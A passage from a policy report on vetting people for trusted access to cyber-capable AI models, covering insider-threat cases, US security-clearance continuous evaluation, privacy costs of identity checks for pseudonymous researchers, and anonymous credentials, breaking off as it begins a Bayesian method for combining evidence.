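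Saboteurs are also often angry, while Williams and the BlackCat group wanted money, so a better comparison for them is the study of bank and finance cases by Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004). People outside the security staff detected 61% of those incidents, and customers alone detected 35%. Investigators used system logs to identify the insider in 74%. The sample was only 23 incidents, but HackerOne's case followed the same course. In a later CERT study of financial fraud, offenders had on average worked for their employer for more than five years before they began, and almost three more years passed before anyone caught them, so a check at hiring would have been years out of date.

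Selection bias affects all of these findings. CERT relied heavily on court records, government investigations and press reports, which over-represent serious crimes with enough evidence to prosecute. Companies often dismiss insiders quietly to avoid publicity, and careful insiders may never be caught. The research probably overstates how often offenders leave clear warnings and digital traces, because offenders who do are easier to catch.

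### Controls that fit these crimes

**Two-person approval** for copying code off the secure network would have made Williams's thefts harder if the second person had the authority to refuse a general manager. For AI access, it is best used for a few dangerous steps, such as building a complete exploit for a system the team hasn't tested before. It fails when the two people collude, so DigitalMint would have gained nothing by having Martin and Martino, who were colleagues, approve each other's work. The second approver should sometimes be someone the first person did not choose, such as a manager from another team or the client.

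**Separation of duties** means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. Trenchant should have given its leak inquiry to people outside Williams's command, for example at its parent company. DigitalMint could have kept a client's insurance limit from the employee negotiating with the attackers. That might slow honest negotiators, who would have to ask a colleague before each offer, but a dishonest one would have much less information to sell.

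Tying access to a client project would help with only some of these crimes. The HackerOne employee would still have seen many customers' reports, because the job was to sort them. The limit would do more to stop someone like Goldberg from using his employer Sygnia's trusted access on a company that had never hired the firm, but he could use other tools instead, as the BlackCat group did. DigitalMint said the attacks took place outside its systems, where its controls could not have detected them.

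Users must not be able to read or alter the logs of their own activity. The published accounts don't say that Williams altered any logs, but someone who can see all of them can learn which actions go unnoticed. Good logs also protect honest staff. If Trenchant's records showed who had opened the Chrome exploits, they could have supported or refuted the fired developer's account before he lost his job.

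When a firm has solid grounds for suspicion, it should remove the suspect's access the same day, before they can destroy evidence or take more. DigitalMint suspended Martino's access on the day the Justice Department told it about the investigation and fired him the next day, according to CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks*. Firms should act just as quickly when employees leave for ordinary reasons, because CERT's researchers found that many people who stole intellectual property did so within a month of resigning. A suspension should be paid and reversible while the firm investigates, since the first suspect may be innocent.

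Finally, colleagues need a way to report concerns that doesn't pass through their manager. A Trenchant employee who suspected Williams would have needed to go to L3Harris or the FBI. An AI developer could take reports directly from staff at its sponsor organisations and promise not to name them to their employer. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so a report should start a check of the logs but should not by itself end anyone's access.

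### The burden on small teams

A two-person testing firm can't separate every duty, and its founders may be the only people able to judge each other's work. If AI developers required the controls of a large company, they would exclude many honest small firms and might gain little, because Trenchant was part of a large company and its controls still failed.

Small firms can instead use someone outside the firm as the second person. A client can confirm the scope and dates of a test by email, provided the AI developer or an auditor can independently check the client's email address. The developer can hold the logs. Two small firms could also review a sample of each other's jobs twice a year, with client names removed.

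The time spent on approvals depends mostly on how many actions need them. A firm with five a week, at five minutes each, would spend about 21 hours a year on them. Reviewing several hundred requests a day would be impossible, and a tired colleague would soon approve them all without reading them.

A tester who works alone has no colleague to ask, and some clients won't take part. In these cases the developer could limit the tester's access to one named job at a time and keep the more dangerous functions off until the client confirms. This would delay an honest tester who needs to start on a Friday night after an attack has begun, so the developer could allow 48 hours of emergency access and check the client's confirmation on Monday.

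## Rechecking approved users, with security clearances as the example

A check at hiring could not have caught Peter Williams, who began selling exploits years later, so a developer also has to recheck people after approving them. The US government does this on a large scale for people with security clearances, which give access to classified information. It used to reinvestigate them every few years, but now relies on continuous evaluation, an automated search of records between formal reviews. Officials usually call this continuous vetting.

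### How someone gets a clearance

A federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor anyone applying for a clearance, for a job that needs one. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Deliberately lying on it is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Investigators compare the applicant's answers with other evidence. For a Secret clearance, they mostly search records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as neighbours and former managers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 2 million background investigations a year, 95% of the government's total, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

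An adjudicator then decides under thirteen guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The adjudicator weighs the whole record, so a large debt counts for less if it came from a divorce or an illness and the applicant is paying it off. The adjudicator must refuse the clearance if doubt remains.

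An AI developer has no good reason to ask about sexual behaviour or psychological conditions. Outside activities, the handling of protected information and finances are much more relevant, though finances are hard for a private company to check.

When an adjudicator wants to refuse or withdraw a contractor's clearance, the contractor receives a Statement of Reasons. The contractor can answer in writing, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal the judge's decision. Lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals review these statements before contractors receive them. In one year, the lawyers rejected 90 of 1,024 statements, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

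The director of the same office said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Employers rarely sponsor people they expect to fail, so the high rate doesn't show that the process is lax.

### Costs and waiting times

The prices below are what DCSA (2025) charges agencies outside the Department of Defense from October 2026. The average investigation times come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, by the Performance Accountability Council, the government body that oversees vetting reform. They cover all moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and all high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances. DCSA presented the contractors' times in September, according to ClearanceJobs.

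| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| First investigation | $455 | $5,890 |
| Reinvestigation under the old system | $410 | $3,230 |
| Continuous evaluation, per year | $83.40 | $83.40 |
| Average time to investigate | 57 days | 82 days |
| Average time for a contractor, start to finish | 197 days | 243 days |

A Top Secret investigation costs far more mainly because people must conduct interviews. When an agency orders extra work, DCSA charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant and $424 for an interview with someone else, but only $12 for a credit check.

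For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, accounting for 126 of the 243 days needed for a Top Secret clearance. One cause is that DCSA worked through its backlog of investigations and sent adjudicators many more finished cases. An AI developer that hires more people to collect evidence could create a similar backlog unless it also has enough people to make decisions.

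The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of people can start work before the final decision. They start after a preliminary decision based on quick checks such as fingerprints. Anthropic similarly gives applicants to its higher tiers a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it.

These times are approximate. Czyz reported that more than 60% of the fiscal year 2024 data that auditors reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete.

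### From reinvestigation to continuous evaluation

Under the old system, agencies reinvestigated people every five or ten years, depending on how sensitive the job was. A person could be arrested or go bankrupt in the first year without the agency learning of it until the next investigation. In 2018 the government also had a backlog of about 725,000 cases and took 411 days to process a Top Secret clearance, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025).

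Agencies moved the whole national security workforce to continuous evaluation by the end of 2022. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

The automated searches cover criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit reports, foreign travel and public records. DCSA is also enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps fingerprints on file and reports later arrests. According to ClearanceJobs, the searches will not flag foreign-born relatives or overseas connections. Jones writes in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

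DCSA sets a threshold for each kind of result, and the system creates an alert when a result meets it. A misdemeanour arrest is enough. According to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, an analyst then confirms that the alert concerns the right person, that it meets the threshold and that nobody has already evaluated the information. Alerts can arrive quickly. The Department of War described an alert in 2021 about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, which reached DCSA the day after the incident.

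If the alert needs more work, investigators follow it up and an adjudicator decides what to do. DCSA can suspend a contractor's clearance in the meantime, but must issue a Statement of Reasons before permanently revoking it, as *What DCSA Actually Does* explains.

Continuous evaluation costs much less than reinvestigation for Top Secret clearances ($417 over five years, compared with $3,230) but about twice as much for Secret clearances ($834 over ten years, compared with $410). The government pays the extra for Secret clearances to learn about problems sooner.

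### What the alert figures show

DCSA estimates that continuous evaluation finds problems about three years earlier for high-risk jobs and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025. DCSA slides from 2021 suggest that it calculates these figures by counting the time from the alert to the date the next reinvestigation was due.

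That method assumes that nobody would have reported the problem before then. The seven-year figure is also higher than expected, since problems spread evenly over a ten-year cycle would give an average of five. Perhaps many of the alerts concern young service members who recently received a Secret clearance. Many of them leave before ten years are up, so the old system might never have found their problems.

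Of the 44,000 valid alerts in the same slides, 19,000 (43%) contained something DCSA didn't already know. The person or somebody else had presumably reported what was in most of the others. Self-reporting and tips from employers therefore seem to matter at least as much as the automated searches.

By late 2025 the searches produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, or 4.5 a year. Czyz reported that the quarterly total rose from about 30,000 in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones, who measured the bars on an unlabelled official chart, estimates that the total then peaked near 125,000 and fell to about 50,000 by the end of the year. The council has not explained the fall.

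These totals depend heavily on what an agency counts as an alert. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter. The department rated 92% of them low risk and 2% high risk, and took 13 days on average to review them.

"Actionable" means only that somebody has to look at the alert. The council's published metrics don't include how many people lost a clearance because of an alert, so outsiders can't tell how many alerts revealed a real danger. They also can't tell how many dangerous people the searches missed.

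DCSA's backlog of follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. Contractors complain that they have no reliable timeline for resolving alerts. Some employees with an open alert keep working in their current trusted jobs but can't move to a new contract. This is hard to defend, because an alert serious enough to block a move should at least lead to a prompt decision about whether the employee can stay in the current job.

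### Jack Teixeira and the warnings his unit kept to itself

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents on the chat service Discord for months before the FBI arrested him in April 2023. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

His supervisors had seen warning signs, but he kept his access throughout. In September 2022 they caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. A month later they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence he didn't need for his job. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading unrelated material.

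The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier if any of them had come forward. The report also criticised poor supervision of night shifts and found that the unit had not received the results of Teixeira's background investigation. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

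Continuous evaluation presumably covered Teixeira while he was leaking, but it looks for records such as arrests and debts, and his conduct at work produced none. The useful evidence was what he read and what his colleagues saw. An AI developer could make reporting easier by defining in advance what a sponsor organisation must report, such as a second warning for using a model outside assigned work. Supervisors would then not have to judge whether an incident was serious enough to report. Leniency when incidents are reported promptly would also help.

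### Aldrich Ames and the money that colleagues noticed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the people he betrayed. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year, but in 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. That November a colleague told the CIA's counterintelligence staff about his spending.

An investigator found the house purchase and large bank deposits, then left for a training course, and nobody took over the inquiry. Ames explained the money by saying that his wife's family was rich. He also passed two polygraph tests while spying. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

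The Senate intelligence committee's review, published that November, found that the CIA had tolerated serious misconduct by its staff and that its security was lax. Continuous evaluation might have flagged the deposits within weeks. But the CIA got the information years before the arrest and failed to finish investigating it. Faster alerts help only if a named person has to close each one by a deadline and check the explanation, in this case by confirming where the family's money came from.

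### What a private developer can copy

A developer can easily copy the parts of the clearance system that use public records or the developer's own. It can set expiry dates for access, rescreen all users when a sanctions list changes, and verify people again when they change jobs. It can also give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals.

A private company can't copy other parts of the clearance process, such as searching police databases, receiving the FBI's arrest notices or seeing reports of suspicious bank deposits. Lying to a private company may break a contract or amount to fraud, but it doesn't normally carry the same criminal risk as lying on the clearance questionnaire. Few developers would pay for investigators to visit neighbours. At the government's price for Top Secret, investigating a full 75-person red team would cost about $442,000.

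Unlike most clearance officials, a developer can see what approved people do with their access. If it retains the customer's data, it can compare a tester's requests with the work described in the application. Teixeira's case suggests that this comparison is more useful than another search of court records.

European law restricts rechecks further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets private companies process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to a check their employer wants, so a signed consent form may not be enough. People can generally demand human review when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff.

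For European users, the developer should let the employer run whatever check national law allows, and should ask the employer only for the date, the type of check and confirmation that the person passed. This is weaker evidence than the record itself, but it means the developer doesn't hold sensitive files that could be stolen. In 2015, hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the US government.

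### A recheck schedule for three tiers

The schedule below uses Anthropic's tiers. OpenAI's Blue and Red could follow the first two columns.

| Event | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval reaches its expiry date | After 24 months: confirm identity, employer and work | After 12 months: also confirm the user list and a recent authorised job | After 6 months: also repeat the review with the government |
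| A sanctions list changes | Rescreen users, companies and declared owners that day | Same | Same |
| A user changes jobs | Organisations remove the user that day; individuals confirm their new work within 30 days | Remove the user that day | Remove the user that day and confirm the removal with a second contact |
| A user recovers a lost account | New live face check | Face check and confirmation from the employer | Pause access until a reviewer has called both |
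| The company changes its name, owners or officers | Repeat the business check within 30 days | Repeat it within 14 days and add no users until then | Pause access until the review is complete |
| The developer suspects misuse | Review the requests and ask the user about them | Ask for proof of authorisation within a day | Pause access first, then investigate |

The intervals are a matter of judgement, since no published study shows how often approved testers later misuse their access. Events should trigger most checks because they indicate when something has changed. Expiry dates are a fallback for unreported changes, and they also remove forgotten accounts.

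A ten-minute yearly check on each of 22,500 Red Team users, enough to fill 300 teams, would take 3,750 hours, or about a year's work for two reviewers. At the government's alert rate, these users would produce about 254 alerts a quarter, or four per working day. A developer would probably get fewer, because it can search fewer records than the government can. Two or three more reviewers could handle four alerts a day if most were as minor as those at Homeland Security.

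The developer should spread expiry dates over the year so that renewals don't all arrive together. A team responding to an attack should get 14 extra days, and nobody should lose access just because the developer is late with its own review.

OpenAI already has one event-driven rule: individuals can lose access if their account security lapses or their paid plan no longer qualifies. Software can check both conditions, so the rule is quick and easy to enforce. But it detects changes in the account, not the person, so a user who joined a hack-for-hire firm last month would keep access as long as their account stayed secure and their plan still qualified. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an expiry date for approval.

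Anthropic lacks access to police and intelligence records, but the US government helps review Specialized applicants, which could partly make up for this. Anthropic hasn't published what the government checks or whether anyone repeats the review. Repeating it would be sensible for the most dangerous tier, and the teams are small enough to make this manageable. The review is probably less informative about foreign applicants, because the US government may hold few records on them.

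### Reasons and appeals

More rechecks will also mean more mistakes, so users need a way to correct them. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after a week but describes no appeal, and OpenAI's support staff can't explain a failed verification. Either company could adopt a short version of the clearance procedure. A second reviewer would check the facts before the company ended a user's access. The user would then be told the reason and have 14 days to reply, and someone who had not worked on the case would decide.

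The developer could name the rule, the dates and the kind of activity without revealing the technical signals it uses to detect misuse. In urgent cases it could suspend access first, provided the 14 days started immediately.

For example, a tester called Maria Santos might lose access because a new sanctions entry has the same name. If the notice mentions a possible sanctions match, she can send proof of her date of birth and a reviewer can restore her access that afternoon. If it says only that she is no longer eligible, she will probably resubmit the same application a week later and get the same answer.

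## Researchers who work under pseudonyms and the privacy cost of identity checks

Sanctions searches, rechecks and appeals all depend on the developer knowing a user's legal name. Some lawful researchers publish useful work but keep their legal names secret. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that investigates Chinese hackers, wrote about Hainan Xiandun in January 2020, about 18 months before US prosecutors announced charges. The account MalwareHunterTeam named the BlackCat ransomware in 2021. A journalist using the name Dissent Doe has reported on data breaches for years.

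To get Defense Access as individuals, pseudonymous researchers would have to show photo ID. Anthropic tells applicants that the name on their evidence must match the person it is verifying, so researchers who wanted their published work to count would also have to connect it to their ID, a link they use a pseudonym to keep private.

### Why researchers hide their names

Legal threats are the best-documented reason researchers use pseudonyms. In August 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher known as Connor Goodwolf. The mayor had said thieves couldn't use the data they stole from the city, and Goodwolf then showed reporters that it contained residents' personal details. The lawsuit gave his legal name. The city dropped the case that autumn, after he agreed to limits on what he could share. In November 2022, police in Malta arrested students who had reported a flaw in a timetable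 app.

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) points out that computer crime laws often fail to distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith research. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes researchers who abandoned projects, stockpiled flaws or left the field. One reported a visit from armed police after emailing people to warn them of a security incident. The testimony is anonymous, so outsiders can't check it.

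In an older US government survey of 414 researchers, which Lawfare still cites, 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor on disclosure. The figure measures fear of legal action more than actual lawsuits. Laws that better protect researchers would help, but they are rare. *Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, reports that only three of the 23 countries that had adopted the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity rules, including Malta, had added explicit protection for researchers.

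Researchers who study governments and criminals also worry about being targeted themselves. In January 2019 the Associated Press reported that undercover operatives had approached two Citizen Lab researchers while the lab was investigating NSO Group. In 2013 a criminal had heroin sent to the home of the journalist Brian Krebs and planned to tip off the police. Employers can also be an obstacle. Michael Lynn resigned from the security firm ISS in 2005 to give a talk about a flaw in Cisco's routers, and both companies then went to court to stop him from repeating it.

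Nobody knows how common threats against researchers are. Doe and Whittaker (2026) could find no systematic study of them, so they ran a pilot survey of researchers and journalists for *Under Pressure*. They advertised it on their own sites and on social media, so people who had received threats were probably more likely to respond.

### What the companies collect and how long they keep it

Persona collects identity documents for OpenAI and Anthropic. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* lists the data collected as an image of the ID, the ID number, date of birth, a photo or video of the face, and a template of the face's geometry. Under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), a check can also draw on device details, approximate location, credit bureaus, phone companies and public registers, depending on what Persona's customer orders.

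The AI company decides how long Persona keeps all this, as Persona explains to users. The retention periods for prompts come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), and from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026).

| Data | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ID image and details (Anthropic) | Persona; Anthropic's staff can view them | Anthropic's verification page gives no period |
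| ID image and details (OpenAI) | Persona | One year, according to Persona's chief executive |
| Face scans | Persona | As the AI company instructs, up to three years after the person's last interaction with Persona |
| Prompts on an individual Claude plan | Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to two years if flagged as a violation, and seven for the safety scores |
| Business prompts to Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Anthropic or the cloud provider | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required |
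| Prompts on an individual ChatGPT account | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer for safety or legal reasons, with no stated limit |

Anthropic should publish how long identity documents are kept, since it says it sets that rule. Until it does, applicants know only Persona's three-year limit, which covers face scans and starts from the last contact with Persona. That contact may come after the identity check.

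The companies also differ on disclosure. Anthropic says it shares verification data outside its fraud-prevention partners only when valid legal process requires it. OpenAI's policy is much broader. It covers personal data in general and allows OpenAI to share it with authorities, "industry peers" or others if OpenAI decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms. OpenAI could reach that decision about a researcher whose work looks like an attack.

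OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that an individual can verify only one account or organisation. A tester who has used their ID for an employer's account may therefore be unable to verify a separate one for independent research.

### When a name is joined to an unpublished flaw

A stolen identity document exposes a researcher to fraud and unwanted visitors, and stolen prompts may reveal a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed. A thief with both would know who has a working exploit, how far the work has got and where that person lives. A software maker that wanted to sue could also ask a court for both records, and the prompts might include half-formed ideas that look worse than the finished report.

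Anthropic leaves the ID images with Persona and keeps the prompts elsewhere, so a thief would have to break into two companies to get everything. This doesn't protect the researcher from Anthropic, whose staff can open the Persona record, or from a court that orders both companies to cooperate. For business customers' Mythos-class prompts, Anthropic says only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, usually after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Security work probably triggers more flags than most work, so researchers can expect more of these reviews and longer retention.

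Some organisations can avoid having their data retained. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several interactions without OpenAI keeping the prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the data can stay on the customer's systems or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys the customer controls, and that OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI now requires the system for projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention. Anthropic also exempts some organisations. Independent researchers on ordinary paid plans get neither arrangement, although they are the most likely to need one.

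### The theft of ID images from Discord's supplier

On 20 September 2025, hackers broke into a customer support system used by Discord. SecurityWeek reported that the breach may have exposed photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The hackers also took names, email addresses, billing information, IP addresses and messages to the support teams.

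*Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach* (Dissent, 2025) noted that the hackers claimed to have 2.1 million ID photos, far more than the 70,000 Discord confirmed. Discord disputed the larger figure, and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were demanding a ransom. Discord blamed 5CA, an outside company, and said its own systems had not been breached, but that makes little difference to the people whose IDs were exposed.

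The images were exposed because people had appealed. Even with a very safe verification system, an AI developer can build up a second store of IDs in its support tickets. Anthropic avoids some of this risk because its staff don't copy the images when they review an appeal. OpenAI asks applicants with technical trouble to send support a screenshot of the error, and it should warn them to cover their ID first.

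### The dispute over Persona's code

On 16 February 2026, a researcher called vmfunc and two colleagues reported that a Persona test site had exposed 2,456 readable source files. The files showed that Persona's software could run 269 kinds of check, compare faces with those of politicians, and help customers report suspicious transactions to financial authorities in the United States and Canada. Public certificate records showed that a Persona server named "openai-watchlistdb" had been running since November 2023, which by vmfunc's count was 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity verification.

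Some readers concluded that OpenAI was reporting its users to the government. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI’s KYC Partner Persona Faces Allegations of Sharing User Crypto Data* reported that neither company had formally responded to the press, though Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, was already arguing with the researchers in public. Persona then published *Post-incident review*, in which Harris (2026) said that no customer data or passwords had been exposed and that every visitor's browser already downloads the same code in a less readable form. Persona took the site down within half an hour of hearing about the post. Harris admitted that the company had no clear policy on such files and no automated scan to find them.

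Song answered the questions about OpenAI in emails, which *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) reproduces in full. He said the OpenAI server compared only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, stored nothing and contained no code for processing faces. He also said that no OpenAI data went to the financial authorities through Persona, and that the exposed code included features most customers never use.

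Song's explanation is plausible, and the code is poor evidence of what Persona did for any one customer. But vmfunc couldn't verify the explanation and counted nine of 18 questions unanswered, including whether Persona told users that it might compare their selfies with politicians' faces. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing an independent audit of its Persona setup. Discord's experience shows why users want one. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Discord told users its suppliers deleted IDs quickly, in most cases immediately, while an archived help page allowed up to seven days for deletion in a Persona trial in Britain.

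People on both sides of the dispute were harassed. The original post listed Persona engineers whose names appeared in the code, some of them recent graduates. They received violent threats, and vmfunc removed the list. In the emails, vmfunc, who was 20, described similar harassment, with strangers looking for whoever they could contact to cause the most hurt.

### Four ways to identify a researcher

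**Full identification** is the current arrangement. The developer can look up a user's name at any time, and its verification company holds the user's identity documents.

Under **escrowed identity**, an outside body would check a researcher's documents, keep the name, and give the developer only a code number and a result, such as "adult, not on a sanctions list". The body would open the file only if misuse had been proven, under rules agreed in advance. An independent panel would have to decide what counts as proof, and no single employee should be able to open a file. Persona already holds the documents, so Anthropic could move towards this arrangement by giving up its staff's routine access. The body would attract thieves. It could also still receive a court order, so a researcher who fears their own government would want it to be in another country.

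**A vouched pseudonym** depends on a platform that already knows who the researcher is. HackerOne runs identity and background checks for some private programmes, and could confirm that a particular profile belongs to someone who passed. The researcher would not have to give their documents to another company, and their record on the platform would count towards getting access. But the AI developer would inherit the platform's mistakes, and the Jia Tan case shows that a good record is not enough without an identity check.

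**An anonymous credential** reveals the least about a user. It proves a fact, such as that the user passed a vetting check, without identifying them.

### How an anonymous credential works

Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical design for anonymous credentials in 2001, and later systems follow roughly the same steps. Suppose a researcher known as Quillfish wants to prove to an AI developer that a trusted body has vetted her.

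1. **The issuer checks her.** She shows her passport and evidence of her work to the issuer, which could be a professional association.
2. **Her device creates a secret number, s.** It sends the issuer a sealed version, which fixes the number without revealing it.
3. **The issuer signs.** Its digital signature covers the sealed number and a few attributes, such as "vetted researcher" and "expires June 2027".
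4. **She proves the attribute.** Her device sends the developer a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid signature on the words "vetted researcher" and that it has not expired. The developer never sees the signature or her name.
5. **The next proof looks different.** Her device adds new random numbers each time, so two proofs can't be matched, even if the issuer and the developer compare records.

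The developer still needs to stop her from opening ten accounts. Her device can therefore calculate a tag for each service:

T = H(service name)<sup>s</sup>

H is a public function that turns the service's name into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from T to s. The proof also shows that the s in the tag is the one the issuer signed. If Quillfish applies to Anthropic twice, Anthropic sees the same tag twice. OpenAI would see a different tag and could not connect it to Anthropic's.

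A developer that monitors for misuse has to link each user's requests within its service, so the tag would belong to a lasting account. Other information could then identify Quillfish. Individual Daybreak users need a paid plan, and a payment card usually carries a name. If she later publishes a flaw she studied with the model, the developer could match the publication to her prompts. The attributes she reveals can also identify her. If an issuer has vetted 5,000 people, of whom 2% share her country and 5% share her speciality, only about five people fit both, assuming the two are unrelated.

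### Personhood credentials and the EU wallet

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024 to help websites distinguish people from AI-run accounts. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which the person can use with different services, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the visits. This would help to enforce a one-account rule, but the credential doesn't show whether its holder is skilled or honest. The scheme also fails when people sell their credentials. Worldcoin issues a similar credential after scanning a person's irises, and in 2023 reporters found sellers offering Worldcoin-verified accounts for $30 or less.

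The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold official identity data and other signed facts. EU law requires every member state to offer one by late December 2026, and Germany planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. People may use pseudonyms with services that have no legal duty to identify them. The law also requires the technology to support unlinkable proofs where a service doesn't need to know who someone is.

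The wallet's main data formats don't fully provide this yet. They use ordinary digital signatures, which look the same each time the wallet shows them. Issuers can supply a batch of single-use credentials so that two websites can't tell they have the same visitor, but an issuer that keeps records could still work with a website to identify the visitor. A group of cryptographers warned about this in 2024 and recommended anonymous credentials instead. In July 2025 Google released free software that can produce zero-knowledge proofs from ordinary signatures, so wallets could add the protection later.

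Researchers can't currently use the wallet for trusted access, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document. They should reconsider, since a signed digital credential is harder to forge than a photographed card and can reveal less about its holder. The wallet would also need a separate credential from a professional body, because a government can confirm someone's age and nationality but usually not their work.

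### How the options compare

| Option | Removing a user | One account per person | Lending access | Sanctions screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full identification | The developer can recognise the person if they reapply | Works for most people | Not prevented, but the developer knows whom to blame | The developer or its vendor can rescreen at any time |
| Escrowed identity | The outside body can recognise the person | Works if every applicant uses the same body | Not prevented; the body can name the holder after proven misuse | The outside body must rescreen and report matches |
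| Vouched pseudonym | The platform must report new accounts held by the same person | Only as good as the platform's checks | Not prevented, though the holder risks a valuable record | The platform must do it, and may not have screened people it never paid |
| Anonymous credential | The developer blocks the tag; the issuer must cancel the credential elsewhere | Works with one issuer and a tag for each service | Hardest to trace | The issuer must sign a recent "not listed" result |

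None of these stops people from lending their access. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's design discourages it by tying all of a user's credentials to one secret, so that lending one means lending them all. This could work if the same secret also opened the user's bank account, but it wouldn't deter someone who had obtained the credential only to sell it.

Sanctions screening is the hardest requirement for the more private options to meet. A US company can be liable for unknowingly serving a sanctioned person, so its lawyers will be reluctant to rely on somebody else's check. Name searches are also unreliable. Song told vmfunc that more than 99% of Persona's matches with sanctions lists and lists of politicians were false, and that 20 entries caused over 40% of the false matches. An escrow body could resolve a false match by checking the person's passport, without telling the developer their name.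 An anonymous credential would need a new screening result whenever a list changed, which would require frequent contact with the issuer.

### Should developers insist on names?

When a user's real name is known, a developer can ban them permanently, the police can question them, and victims can sue them. People also tend to be more careful when their own name is on the record. Marcus Hutchins, who blogged as MalwareTech, is an example of why a pseudonym can worry a reviewer. He stopped the WannaCry attack in May 2017, and newspapers published his name within days. In August the FBI arrested him over banking malware he had helped to create years earlier. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and the judge took his later work into account and did not send him to prison. But knowing his name in May would not have helped a reviewer, because nobody had yet charged him publicly.

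Requiring real names works least well against states, which can supply a real citizen with a real passport and then refuse to extradite them. All of the accused in the i-SOON case were still at large when US prosecutors announced the charges. The threat of prosecution mostly affects people the police can arrest, and it did not stop Peter Williams, who was one of them.

Names are still useful, since opportunists and ordinary criminals are far more common than spies. But a developer gains little from being able to see a name every day, as long as somebody can produce it when there is good evidence of a crime. For individuals who want Defense Access, escrow would keep most of the deterrent effect and reduce the harm from a leak. It would cost more than the present check and take longer to open in an emergency, but the developer could suspend the account immediately without knowing whose it was.

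Until such a body exists, a developer could have one reviewer confirm that a pseudonymous record belongs to the applicant by asking the applicant to post a one-time code on the pseudonymous profile. The reviewer would then save the result but not the pseudonym. An impostor would still need a real identity and a real record to pass, and anyone who later stole the developer's files would not find a list linking identities to pseudonyms.

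## Combining the evidence into a decision

By the end of a review, a developer may have a passport, a company registration, two certificates and a client's reference. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence like this. It starts from the base rate, the share of applicants who are malicious before any check, and expresses it as odds. If one applicant in 100 is malicious, the odds are 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence then changes them:

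odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | malicious) ÷ P(evidence | honest)

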